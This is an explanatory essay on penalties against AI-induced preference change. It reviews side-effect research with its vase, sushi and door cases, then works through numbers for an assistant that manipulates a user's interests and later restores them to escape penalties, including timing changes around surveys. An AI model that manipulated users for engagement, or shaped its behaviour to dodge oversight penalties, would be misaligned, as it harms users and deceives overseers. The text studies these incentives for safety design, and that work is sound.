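# Offsetting and reversal incentives under penalties on human preference change

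## Background: penalties on preference change and their baselines

A preference-shift penalty is a term subtracted from an AI system's objective that grows as a person's preferences move away from some reference. Researchers have studied such penalties mainly for recommender systems, which choose what a user of a video site or news feed sees next, but the idea applies to any system that deals with the same person over a long time. Suppose a company runs an assistant that suggests articles to a user named Ana. The company rewards the assistant for engagement, so each article Ana opens raises its reward. The company doesn't want the assistant to change Ana's tastes to get more clicks, so it subtracts a penalty whenever her interests differ from what they would have been without the assistant.

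The assistant can keep that penalty low by leaving Ana's tastes alone, by changing them and later changing them back, or by undoing an interest she developed with its help. The last two are examples of what AI safety research calls offsetting, in which a system cancels an effect of its own action and so returns to the reference. Offsetting is a reversal when the system first manipulates a person and then steers them back.

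### Why engagement rewards a change of preferences

A system can have an incentive to manipulate people even if nobody designed it to. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because a strong taste for one kind of content brings more clicks than a lukewarm interest in many. If designers optimize a system over a long horizon, counting the reward from many future interactions and not only the next one, the system can gain by using early interactions to move the user toward tastes that bring more reward. Ordinary engagement measures don't penalize this, so a system could overwrite a user's preferences completely and still score well as long as the user kept clicking. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social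 Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) raises the same worry about personal assistants that act on a user's behalf, which may acquire a hidden incentive to make the user's preferences more predictable.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a toy model in which a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further exposure at +100. The total is zero after two periods and positive after that, so for any horizon longer than two periods, the best policy is to make Bob a conspiracy theorist, although he would have objected at the start.

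Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for settings with two possible sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward the system can reach after the change exceeds the best average without it by some margin, every optimal policy causes the change once the horizon is long enough. The theorem explains why a system would manipulate someone, but because it assumes the person cannot change back, it leaves open whether the system would ever restore their original preferences.

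Shortening the system's planning horizon solves the problem only for influence whose reward is delayed. Clickbait increases reward immediately and reduces it only later, when users lose trust in the recommendations. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose clickbait because the later loss falls outside its horizon.

These results are about objectives, and there is less evidence about deployed systems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the Claude assistant and, separately, conversations on which users had sent feedback. In the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgments or actions. (Severe cases were rare, fewer than one in a thousand conversations for even the most common type.) So short-term approval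 can reward influence that people may come to regret. The study did not examine penalties on preference change, and it offers no evidence that any assistant steers people back afterwards.

### Why designers penalize change in general

The obvious remedy, rewarding only good changes in a person's preferences, requires specifying which changes are good. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call this an unenviable task. They class preferences as "delicate" parts of the world, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for them and easy to do harm by acting on them deliberately. Their example is political beliefs. There may be no defensible ranking of such beliefs, and even if there were, few people would trust the makers of a recommender to code it.

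The same difficulty had come up earlier with AI systems that act on the physical world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) observe in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a list of prohibitions (kill nobody, imprison nobody, and so on) has to get longer as a system becomes more powerful. They propose penalizing impact in general. Carroll and colleagues apply this strategy to preferences. The designer names a few "safe shifts", courses of preference change that seem unlikely to be harmful, and the system is penalized for departing from them.

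This spares the designer from having to define manipulation, but the system also incurs a penalty for good changes that are not on the list. A forum post, *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes*, describes a person who doubts an exotic recipe, tries the dish that a cooking AI makes from it, and ends up loving it. The same AI might instead talk the person into ordering toast so that it never has to bake a cake. A penalty on distance alone applies to both changes.

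### The general form

Let $\theta_t$ be Ana's preference state, which is what she wants at time $t$, written as a number, a vector or a reward function that can change. Let $b_t$ be the baseline, the reference preference state with which the actual one is compared. The assistant's total reward in a period is then

$$R_t = r_t - \lambda \, d(\theta_t, b_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward (here, engagement), $d$ measures how far the actual state lies from the baseline, and $\lambda \geq 0$ is the penalty weight, the number that sets how much a unit of deviation costs against a unit of reward. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give this formula for systems that act on a physical environment, with the state of the environment in the place of $\theta_t$. Most proposals in that field fit it.

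The assistant pursues only engagement when $\lambda$ is zero, and does nothing that might change Ana's preferences when $\lambda$ is very large. At values in between, it will accept the penalty if the gain in engagement is large enough. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want the ordinary reward to have an upper bound and the penalty to have none.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, replace the penalty with a budget for deviation accumulated over the whole interaction and a cap on deviation at any one moment. It is unclear whether this helps with offsetting. Every period the person spends away from the baseline uses up some of the budget, so a system can still gain by bringing the person back early. Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit the speed of change, but it bounds the distance from the baseline, so a sudden return to the baseline never breaches it.

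The formula leaves three things for the designer to choose: the baseline, the measure of distance, and the time at which the charge falls.

The measure of distance depends on how the designer represents the preference state. For a vector, ordinary straight-line distance is enough. For a probability distribution over a person's choices or rankings, Kanwal and Tran suggest standard statistical measures of the distance between distributions. Carroll and colleagues use engagement, measuring how much less the user would have valued the chosen items under the baseline preferences. These details can matter a good deal. Kanwal and Tran, for instance, compare the *expected* preference state with and without the system's influence. A policy that pushed a person three points up or three points down with equal probability would leave the expectation unchanged and so count as no influence.

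As for timing, the designer may charge for the deviation in every period. This is how Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write their penalty for physical side effects, and if the baseline stays put, a lasting deviation then costs the system again and again. Alternatively the designer may charge only for the increase in distance since the previous period, and give a refund for any decrease. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, review a proposal of this kind and note that its charges add up to a charge on the final state alone. Without discounting, the reason is that the intermediate terms cancel:

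$$(d_1 - d_0) + (d_2 - d_1) + \dots + (d_T - d_{T-1}) = d_T - d_0.$$

This leaves out what happened along the way. A further option is to compute a single penalty at the start, by predicting what would happen under the system's policy and what would happen if it did nothing, then comparing the two. Krakovna discusses this option in a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), written under the name Vika.

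### Three baselines

Two of the three baselines below require an inaction policy, the default behaviour that counts as the system doing nothing. For a chat assistant, this might be silence. A recommender has to show something, so Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations. Inaction can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues note that a self-driving car that does nothing will crash. Inaction may also be the wrong standard. For a teaching system, Kanwal and Tran suggest a comparison with a human tutor. Vika states that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen.

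The *initial-preference baseline* is the set of preferences the person had when the system began to act, so $b_t = \theta_0$ for all $t$. Carroll and colleagues introduce it as a very crude proposal, because people's preferences also change on their own, and a system that only minimized distance from this baseline would try to prevent that change. Drawing on the philosopher L. A. Paul, Tomašev and colleagues raise the deeper objection that some experiences transform what a person cares about, and that anchoring people to their present values may keep them from having such experiences.

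The *natural-shift baseline* is the path a person's preferences would have taken if the system had been inactive, or had acted randomly, from the start. It includes changes that would have happened anyway. Carroll and colleagues would ideally base it on a user who could access and take in all content, rather than the small, biased selection a recommender offers. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so they use a random recommender as an approximation.

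The *stepwise baseline* is the state that would have resulted if the system had done nothing instead of its latest action. Researchers studying physical side effects adopted it to address the case of a robot that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward and puts the vase back. Under this baseline, the system is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change. But some effects are delayed. A book that Ana reads today may alter her interests only next month, and by then the alteration is already part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add rollouts, which predict what would happen if the system did nothing from a given state onward. They compare the rollout that follows the action with the rollout that follows inaction.

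### Ana's interest over five periods

In a small example, Ana's interest in astronomy is 4 on a ten-point scale and would stay there without the assistant. The assistant acts over five periods. In each period it can set her interest to 7, set it back to 4, or do nothing, and a level it sets persists until it acts again. The distance between two levels is the absolute difference between them. The example simplifies how people's interests change, and it assumes that a restored 4 is as good as the original.

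Suppose the assistant raises Ana's interest to 7 in the first period and then does nothing more. The initial-preference and natural-shift baselines are both 4 in every period, since her interest would not have changed by itself. (The baselines would differ if, for example, a friend had been about to lend her a telescope, which would have raised her interest to 5.) The deviation from either baseline is 3 in each of the five periods. A penalty applied in every period totals $15\lambda$, and a penalty applied only to the final state is $3\lambda$.

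The stepwise baseline is 4 in the first period, because inaction would have left Ana at 4, and the deviation is again 3. From the second period on, inaction would leave her at 7, where she already is, so the deviation is zero. The total is $3\lambda$, the same as for the penalty on the final state. But with a final-state penalty and a baseline of 4, the assistant can still avoid the penalty by returning Ana to 4 before the fifth period ends. With the stepwise baseline, it incurs the whole penalty in the first period and can't remove it later.

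Ana might have moved from 4 to 7 in two ways. The assistant may have shown her sensational stories about killer asteroids because she clicks more when she is excited, or she may have asked it to help her understand the night sky and grown fond of the subject as she learned. The preference states are the same in both cases, and the formula has no term for how she came to hold them. The question in the first case is whether the penalty rewards the assistant for manipulating Ana and then returning her to 4, and in the second, whether it rewards the assistant for undoing a change that came from helping her.

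## Offsetting in penalties on side effects in the physical world

Versions of both questions arose earlier in research on side effects, which are changes an AI system makes to its surroundings that its task does not require. The usual example is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room. Researchers who tried to penalize side effects found that some penalties gave the robot a reason to undo the good results of its own work.

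A side-effect penalty can compare the world with its state when the agent started, which is the physical counterpart of the initial-preference baseline. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a conveyor belt that carries a sushi dish toward a hungry customer. When the customer eats the dish, the world moves away from its starting state, so an agent with this baseline gains by taking the dish off the belt. The inaction baseline, which corresponds to the natural-shift baseline, removes that incentive because the customer would eat the dish even if the agent did nothing from the start. The idea goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein, who compare the actual world with one in which nobody switched the AI on.

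### The vase on the conveyor belt

The inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own work when its task is to prevent something. For example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the designer gives the agent a reward $r$ for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent therefore incurs a penalty in every period in which the vase stays whole. It can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break, and it still keeps the reward.

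Suppose $n$ periods remain after the rescue, the whole vase deviates from the baseline by $d$ in each of them, and the agent can get the vase broken after $k$ periods, with $k < n$. Without discounting, its options are worth

$$\text{do nothing: } 0 \qquad \text{rescue and keep: } r - n\lambda d \qquad \text{rescue and break: } r - k\lambda d$$

Breaking the vase beats keeping it whenever $\lambda d$ is positive. A higher penalty weight increases the gain from breaking it, until the rescue itself stops being worthwhile. A lower weight shrinks the gain without removing it. So the designer can't solve the problem by adjusting $\lambda$. (Krakovna's early name for the behaviour, which the forum post *Worrying about the Vase* quotes, was "overcompensation", with "offsetting" as an alternative.)

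### Tests in gridworlds, 2018 and 2019

Krakovna and colleagues built this case as a gridworld, a small board on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasted 20 steps. Krakovna recalled in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that in the first version, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward. They fixed this by changing the board so that the agent could never catch up with a vase it had put back. Krakovna called this a bit of a hack and came to think that the reward in this test was badly designed.

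The agents trained for 10,000 episodes using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. For each penalty, the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the weight that scored highest on a performance measure hidden from the agent. A score of 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant offsetting.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. It had no reason to touch the vase again after the rescue, so any offsetting in the other agents came from the penalty. With the starting-state baseline, every agent kept the vase safe because it was whole at the start, but most of the penalties made the agent take the customer's sushi. With the inaction baseline, the agents left the sushi alone, but whether they also left the vase alone depended on how the researchers measured the deviation.

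The two main measures were relative reachability and attainable utility. Relative reachability is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states of the world, compared with the baseline. Attainable utility makes the same comparison for how well the agent could do on a range of other goals. Either measure can count losses alone or both losses and gains. A discounted measure treats a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while an undiscounted one reflects only whether the agent can get there. The agents with the inaction baseline behaved as follows in the vase test.

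| Measure of deviation | Only losses count | Gains count too |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, discounted | offset | offset |
| Relative reachability, undiscounted | did not offset | offset |
| Attainable utility, discounted | offset some of the time | offset |

The researchers attributed the mixed result in the last row to learning that had probably not converged. They also tried a simpler measure, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. Agents offset when the measure was discounted but not when it was undiscounted.

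A discounted measure penalizes a whole vase because reaching a state with a broken vase takes a few steps, which count as a small loss. That loss, repeated every period, was enough to make the agent break the vase. An undiscounted measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for a whole vase, because the agent can still break it at any time, so the agent had no penalty to offset.

A designer who also wants to penalize reversible changes cannot use that solution. A preference-shift penalty normally covers reversible changes, since it applies to a change in Ana's interests whether or not they could change back.

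Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) ran a second test of the same kind in *Conservative Agency*. Their agents planned up to nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the board, and two of them differed only in their baseline. The agent with the inaction baseline rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back. The agent with the stepwise baseline rescued it too, but left it where it was safe. An agent that used relative reachability with an inaction baseline also put the vase back.

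### Why a stepwise agent leaves the vase alone

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to prevent this behaviour, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a variant of it in a revised version of their paper. Because the comparison restarts at every step, the agent is penalised when it lifts the vase off the belt, for the difference between a rescued vase and one still heading for the end of the belt. It receives the reward at the same step. From the next step on, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so the deviation stays at zero and putting the vase back would not reduce the agent's penalty.

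In the revised version's tests, no agent with a stepwise baseline offset the rescue or took the sushi, whichever measure of deviation it used. Turner and colleagues also meant the baseline to account for how people respond to the agent, which has further consequences when the penalty concerns people's preferences.

To deter the agent from putting the vase back, the stepwise baseline needs rollouts, because the vase is still whole when it lands on the belt. Let $s_t, s_{t+1}, s_{t+2}, \dots$ be the states in the rollout that follows the agent's action, and $s'_t, s'_{t+1}, s'_{t+2}, \dots$ the states in the rollout that follows inaction. For the simplest of their measures, Krakovna and colleagues' penalty amounts to a weighted average of the differences between the two:

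$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\, d(s_{t+k}, s'_{t+k})$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later differences less weight. Turner and colleagues compare the two courses at a single later step, which is easier to compute but leaves out anything that happens after that step. Either method penalizes the agent for the future breakage as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

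### The open door and the red light

Rollouts penalize the agent in advance for damage it sets in motion, but give it no reason to prevent that damage afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an agent whose task is to go to the store. The agent has to open the front door to leave the house, and if the door stays open, the wind will blow in and knock over a vase.

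If a broken vase carries a penalty of 10 points, the agent receives that penalty when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it does nothing more and so predicts the broken vase. Closing the door later doesn't remove the penalty. Once the door is open, inaction leads to a broken vase, so the agent receives no further penalty for walking away. Closing the door would be a departure from this new default, and Krakovna noted in the AXRP interview that the stepwise baseline would penalize it. An inaction baseline gives the right incentive here. The vase would be whole if the agent had stayed at home, so the agent avoids the 10-point penalty by closing the door behind it.

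Vika adds a case with higher stakes. An agent has to drive along a straight road, where a pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. When the agent accelerates, the rollout makes it incur the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. Hitting the pedestrian is then the default outcome, so a stepwise agent has no incentive to stop and would probably be penalized for stopping. Under an inaction baseline, the car never leaves its starting point and the pedestrian is unharmed, so the agent has a reason to brake. Braking is a form of offsetting because it cancels the earlier acceleration.

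Both cases are analyzed only in theory. The experiments in the 2020 paper test for side effects and for interference like that in the sushi example, but none includes a door that the agent should close.

Lindner and colleagues point to a related weakness of rollouts. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing in the rollout, because the rollout assumes it does nothing after take-off. They suggest rollouts that follow some other policy, such as the agent's own. But letting the agent plan ahead can bring offsetting back. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that chooses all its actions for a fixed window of time and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. This amounts to an inaction baseline that restarts with each window. The agent can then close doors it has opened, but it can also offset anything it achieved earlier in the window, and the comparison still ignores effects that arrive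 after the window ends.

### When an agent should undo its own effects

By 2020 Krakovna had changed her view of offsetting. The earlier paper treated it as a fault to be designed out, and favored the stepwise baseline partly for that reason. The 2020 paper holds that undoing an effect is bad if the effect is part of the task's objective and good otherwise. The agent takes the vase off the belt to keep it from breaking, so it should leave the vase whole afterward. It opens the door only to get to the store, so it should close the door. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to offset in both cases, and the inaction baseline creates it in both.

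Krakovna and colleagues propose to keep the inaction baseline and change the reward. The designer would reward the agent for every period in which the vase is whole, instead of once for rescuing it. With a reward of $r$ per period, keeping the vase for $n$ periods is worth $n(r - \lambda d)$ and breaking it after $k$ periods is worth $k(r - \lambda d)$. Keeping it is now better as long as $r > \lambda d$, so the designer can find a penalty weight that works. Leaving the door open earns no such reward, so the agent still gains by closing it.

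They defend this as a sensible division of labour. Nobody can list everything an agent should leave alone, so the penalty has to be general. Designers have to specify what the agent should do anyway, and that includes saying which results belong to the task.

It is doubtful that designers can write all the wanted consequences of important tasks into the reward. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of an AI that develops a cure for cancer. The cure matters because people will live longer and do things with their lives, and a designer would have to include all of those consequences in the reward to protect them from the penalty. Krakovna agreed that this was difficult and had no settled answer.

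A variant avoids the list by restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent receives a reward. The rescued vase then becomes part of the baseline as soon as the agent is rewarded for it, but the open door does not, because opening it brings no reward. Vika's post limits this to tasks with rare rewards that come only for real achievements. If designers also reward progress, as they often do to speed up learning, the baseline would restart at the wrong moments. An assistant that gets a small reward for every click would be an extreme case, since its baseline would restart almost continually.

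Lindner and colleagues explain more precisely why unwanted offsetting arises. Designers usually reward a sign that the task is complete, such as the vase being off the belt. They often give no reward for the consequences that made the task worth doing, such as the vase surviving, because in all but simple tasks they cannot assign a reward to every one. The penalty then counts those consequences as deviations, and no reward counterbalances it. An agent should be free to undo only instrumental states, which it passed through just to get the task done.

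They raise three objections to rewarding every state in which the task is complete:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it pursue those states and ignore harm that comes with them. The condition $r > \lambda d$ shows why, since the reward has to outweigh everything in $d$, including any real damage.
- Many tasks have no moment of completion. The agent collects rewards throughout, and it is unclear which states should count as finished.
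- An agent that goes on earning after the task is done has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which states cause which others. The designer would use the graph to identify the direct effects of the goal state, forbid the agent to interfere with those, and let it offset anything else. This requires a correct graph and a task with a definite goal. They offered the idea as a direction for research and concluded that offsetting remained unsolved.

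The criterion also leaves out the passage of time. Naiff and Goel observe that reversing a change made long ago may do severe harm, because other people may have made decisions that rely on it. If a family has moved its furniture to suit a door that a robot left open for a year, closing the door is no longer neutral, even though leaving it open was never part of the robot's task. Undoing an interest that a person has built plans around could also do harm.

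### Later work

Later papers have tended to reuse these baselines. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats the vase argument in nearly the same words. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts the stepwise baseline because it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on Turner and colleagues' attainable-utility penalty, but its main changes are to how actions are scored and to the penalty weight, which it adjusts during operation. Adjusting the weight does not help with the vase under an inaction baseline, as the arithmetic above shows.

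*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) tests a different kind of penalty and proves that its size depends only on the agent's final impact. In gridworld tests, the penalty could prevent side effects while still allowing agents to complete their tasks. Combined with an inaction baseline, such a penalty would not remove the incentive in the vase case, since an agent that broke the vase just before the end would incur no penalty.

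*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures side effects in language-model agents that use software tools. It counts every change an agent writes to shared data outside what the user authorized. The paper argues that checking the final state is not enough to measure this. An unauthorized change counts even if the agent later reverses it, so reversing it would not improve the agent's score. But the benchmark does not train agents with a penalty, so it can't show whether a penalty would lead today's agents to offset. The direct evidence for that still comes mainly from the experiments on small boards in 2018 and 2019.

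### What carries over to a person's preferences

The incentive to break the rescued vase depends on three features. First, the agent can reverse the rescue. Second, the rescued vase adds to the penalty for as long as it stays whole. When the measure of deviation registered no loss, the agents left the vase alone. Third, the agent has already collected the reward for the rescue, so it loses no reward by breaking the vase. A change in Ana's interests can have the same features. An assistant that has excited her with stories about killer asteroids may be able to steer her interest back down from 7 to 4. Until it does, the difference of 3 adds to its penalty in every period. The clicks it gained while she was excited stay in its total reward even if her interest later falls.

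## Manipulating a person and then steering them back

Whether an assistant would gain by manipulating Ana and then steering her back depends largely on when it incurs the penalty. To isolate the effect of timing, suppose the designer always uses the natural-shift baseline, which is an interest of 4 in every period of the five-period example. As before, the assistant can move Ana's interest between 4 and 7. Suppose also that its reward in each period equals her interest, because she opens more articles when she is more interested.

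Before any penalty, leaving Ana alone earns 5 × 4 = 20. Raising her interest in the first period and keeping it raised earns 5 × 7 = 35. Raising it in the first period and restoring it in the last earns 4 × 7 + 4 = 32.

### Where each motive comes from

The task reward gives the assistant a reason to manipulate Ana. Without a penalty, the assistant would raise her interest and leave it raised, since restoring it loses 3 points of reward. If the reward did not depend on her interest, the assistant would have no reason to change it, because the penalty is already zero when Ana is at the baseline.

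The assistant steers her back to avoid the penalty. It does this only if the penalty it avoids outweighs the clicks it loses.

The designer never wanted the assistant to manipulate Ana, whereas in the case of the vase on the conveyor belt, the designer wanted the agent to rescue the vase and the penalty led the agent to undo the rescue. Restoring Ana can therefore even look like the penalty's intended effect. But if the assistant can cancel the penalty by restoring her, the penalty may no longer deter it from manipulating her.

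### A charge on the final state

Suppose the designer charges only for the distance between Ana's interest and the baseline in the fifth period. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the totals are

$$\text{leave alone: } 20 \qquad \text{raise for good: } 35 - 3\lambda \qquad \text{raise and restore: } 32$$

When the weight $\lambda$ is below 1, the assistant does best to raise Ana's interest permanently. Above 1, it does best to raise her interest and then restore it at the end. Reversal earns 12 more than leaving her alone at every weight, so leaving her alone is never the best choice. A designer who noticed the manipulation and increased $\lambda$ from 2 to 200 would not change the assistant's behavior.

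The penalty fails here because the assistant can restore Ana. If it could not, it would choose between leaving her alone, worth 20, and manipulating her, worth $35 - 3\lambda$, and any weight above 5 would stop the manipulation. If it instead gets one attempt to restore her, in the last period, which fails with probability $p$ and leaves her at 7, then manipulation followed by that attempt is worth $32 + 3p - 3\lambda p$ on average. This falls below 20 only when $\lambda$ exceeds $1 + 4/p$, which is 41 for a failure rate of one in ten. At that weight, the penalty for a single point of accidental deviation would be about twice what the assistant earns by leaving Ana alone for all five periods.

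Her interest could not realistically jump by three points at once, but the result does not depend on this. If her interest can move by only one point per period, up to a maximum of 7, the best complete reversal takes her through 5, 6, 6, 5 and 4 and earns 26, which is still more than 20. The assistant prefers to bring her only part of the way back at weights between 1 and 3, and all the way back at weights above 3.

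A person may return to their original preferences without being steered. In their toy model of a system that exposes Bob to conspiracy theories, Carroll and colleagues assume that he returns to his original outlook whenever the system does nothing. If the penalty applied only to Bob's final state, the system could show him conspiracy theories until just before the end and then stop.

*Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) uses a gridworld with the same structure. An agent can cross the board by a corridor, which takes 10 moves, or go straight through some doors, which takes 6 moves if it leaves them open and 8 if it closes them behind it. It loses 10 points for leaving a door open. A larger penalty would never make the agent take the corridor, because closing the doors avoids the penalty and is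 still two moves shorter. Smith and colleagues want the agent to open and close the doors, and a door that stands open for a moment does no harm. A penalty on Ana's final interest rests on the same assumption, that nothing important happens while her interest is at 7.

A penalty that rewards the assistant for reducing the deviation is also equivalent to penalizing only the final deviation, so reversing the manipulation again leaves no net penalty. (A stepwise baseline gives no such reward.) An assistant that discounts later rewards would give this reward less weight than the earlier penalty, but the version that Naiff and Goel review scales the terms so that they cancel even then.

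A penalty can also come long after the task ends. One measure that Armstrong and Levinstein propose depends on what traces of the AI can be found at some future time, perhaps 50 years ahead. They compare this to a nineteenth-century Londoner of whom no record remains, and who very likely had little impact. By this measure, a manipulation whose effects had faded after 50 years would count as no impact, even if it had mattered a great deal to the person at the time.

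### A charge in every period

Now suppose the designer charges for the deviation in every period. If the assistant keeps Ana's interest at 7 for $k$ of the five periods, it earns 3 extra and loses $3\lambda$ in each of them, so its total is

$$20 + 3k(1 - \lambda).$$

Below a weight of 1, each additional period at 7 adds to the total, so the assistant manipulates her permanently. Above 1, each additional period reduces the total, so the assistant leaves her alone. At exactly 1, every course of action earns 20. Reversal is therefore never strictly better than both alternatives. With a penalty in every period, the designer can stop the manipulation by setting the weight above 1, whereas no weight on the final penalty could stop it.

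This result depends on the reward arriving evenly. Suppose the assistant also gets a one-off gain of 10 if Ana's interest is at 7 in the first period, perhaps a commission on a telescope she buys while excited. The totals for all three cases are as follows.

| What the assistant does | Charge on the final state | Charge in every period | Charge in every period, with the one-off gain |
|---|---|---|---|
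| Leaves Ana at 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Keeps her at 7 throughout | 35 − 3λ | 35 − 15λ | 45 − 15λ |
| Restores her in the fifth period | 32 | 32 − 12λ | 42 − 12λ |
| Restores her in the second period | 23 | 23 − 3λ | 33 − 3λ |

With the one-off gain, permanent manipulation is still the best policy below a weight of 1. Above 1, the assistant does better the less time Ana spends at 7, but one period is enough to sell the telescope. Selling it and restoring her straight away earns $33 - 3\lambda$, which is more than the 20 from leaving her alone when $\lambda$ is below 13/3, or about 4.3. Brief manipulation followed by restoration is therefore now the best policy for weights between 1 and about 4.3. At a weight of 2, for example, it earns 27, compared with 20 for leaving her alone and 15 for keeping her at 7.

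A one-off gain of $G$ from a sale widens this range by $G/3$, because Ana's deviation is 3. A designer who had found by trial that a weight of 2 prevented manipulation would have to find a new weight if their company then began to sell telescopes.

### When reversal pays

A single condition covers all of these cases. Let $g_t$ be the extra reward that the assistant gets in period $t$ if Ana's interest is at 7 instead of 4, and let $\lambda_t$ be the penalty weight in that period. If the assistant can move her interest freely, it does best to have her at 7 in exactly the periods in which

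$$g_t > 3\lambda_t.$$

Reversal is worthwhile when this condition holds in one period and fails in a later one. If only the final state is penalized, the weight is zero in the first four periods, so the condition holds there however large the final penalty is. With a steady reward and a steady penalty, it holds in every period or in none. The telescope makes $g_1$ equal to 13 while the later gains stay at 3, so with a weight between 1 and 13/3 the condition holds in the first period and fails afterward. Reversal is therefore worthwhile when the gain comes in a short interval and the penalty is small or late.

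A novelty that wears off has the same effect as a sale. If Ana clicks on everything about asteroids in the first week but on little by the third, the gain falls while the penalty stays the same, and at some point the assistant does better by restoring her earlier interests. Occasional measurement has a similar effect to a final penalty. If the company surveys Ana's interests only in the third and fifth periods and bases the penalty on those surveys, the assistant does best at any weight above 1 to have her at 4 in those two periods and at 7 in the other three.

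The assistant does not have to plan the reversal. With the telescope and a weight of 2, an assistant that considers only the current period compares $17 - 6 = 11$ with 4 in the first period and raises her interest. In the second, it compares $7 - 6 = 1$ with 4 and restores it. An assistant that plans all five periods in advance does the same, so shortening the planning horizon does not help in this example, where the gain comes at once and restoring her interest takes no time.

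A hard limit can produce reversal even without a one-off gain. Suppose the deviation budget that Kanwal and Tran propose is 6, their cap is at least 3, and an assistant can choose only between 4 and 7. It may then keep Ana at 7 for at most two periods. An assistant that maximizes clicks would use both periods and return her to 4 for the other three, for a total of 26. Under a penalty, by contrast, a steady reward led the assistant to keep her at 7 in every period or in none. Kanwal and Tran, however, combine the budget with other constraints, and their proposed system pursues an estimate of the person's well-being instead of clicks.

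### What restoration leaves behind

After the assistant has restored Ana's interest to 4, she still owns the telescope. Formal models of changing preferences can easily express this. Carroll and colleagues represent the state of the world separately from the person's reward function, and Kanwal and Tran add a variable for the person's beliefs. A penalty on the preference state alone falls back to zero when that state returns to its original value, even if the world or the person's beliefs have changed.

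Purchases are the most familiar example. According to *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), recommenders have been able to make shoppers buy more or buy specific items. Consent can outlast a preference in the same way. If Ana agrees to a two-year subscription while her interest is at 7, the contract still binds her when her interest has fallen to 4.

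A vote can have much larger consequences. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter whose vote decides the election. The voter chooses one candidate over the other partly because there were apricots instead of biscuits. They argue that this should still count as low impact, because many minor effects could have swung such a close election and the AI could not have predicted this one. That argument would not apply to an assistant that deliberately changed someone's political views for a day, because the effect on the vote would be predictable and intended. Changing the voter's views back the next day would not change the election result.

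Some of the remaining effects are psychological. Even after Ana's interest has faded, the asteroid stories may leave her with an exaggerated idea of the danger and a memory of being frightened. She may also trust the assistant less, as users do in the clickbait example. A scale that measures interest in astronomy doesn't measure any of these effects.

People's actions while their preferences are shifted can change those preferences further. Kanwal and Tran review studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected one less. This happens most often when the original preferences were weak or uncertain. Difficult choices can leave lasting changes in how the brain represents value, and people who have invested in a failing course of action tend to persist with it. So Ana may stay interested in astronomy partly because she has paid for a telescope. If the penalty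 includes this effect, the assistant has to steer her against a commitment she has since made. Otherwise, the effect remains without a penalty to the assistant. How completely people can return to an earlier state of mind is also an empirical question, and the numerical example assumes the best case.

When a penalty applies in every period, the assistant has an incentive to manipulate Ana and then steer her back only if the gain comes within a short interval. Such gains often come from actions that a person cannot easily take back, such as a purchase, a signature or a vote. The assistant therefore has the most reason to restore Ana's preferences in cases where doing so reverses few of the manipulation's effects.

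A designer could try to penalize changes in more than the preference state. In Carroll and colleagues' model of Bob, the changing state includes anything that affects how he evaluates the system's actions, including his beliefs and emotions. They also count a system as influencing someone if it changes any part of the path that the person's reward function takes, even if the endpoint stays the same. By this definition, an assistant that raises Ana's interest and then returns it to its original level has influenced her. But the definition doesn't measure how much influence occurred, which a designer would need to know to set the size of the penalty. Extending the penalty to what Ana owns or has agreed to would create a different problem, because it would apply to every purchase the assistant helped her make, including those she wanted.

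### Whether restoring is better for the person

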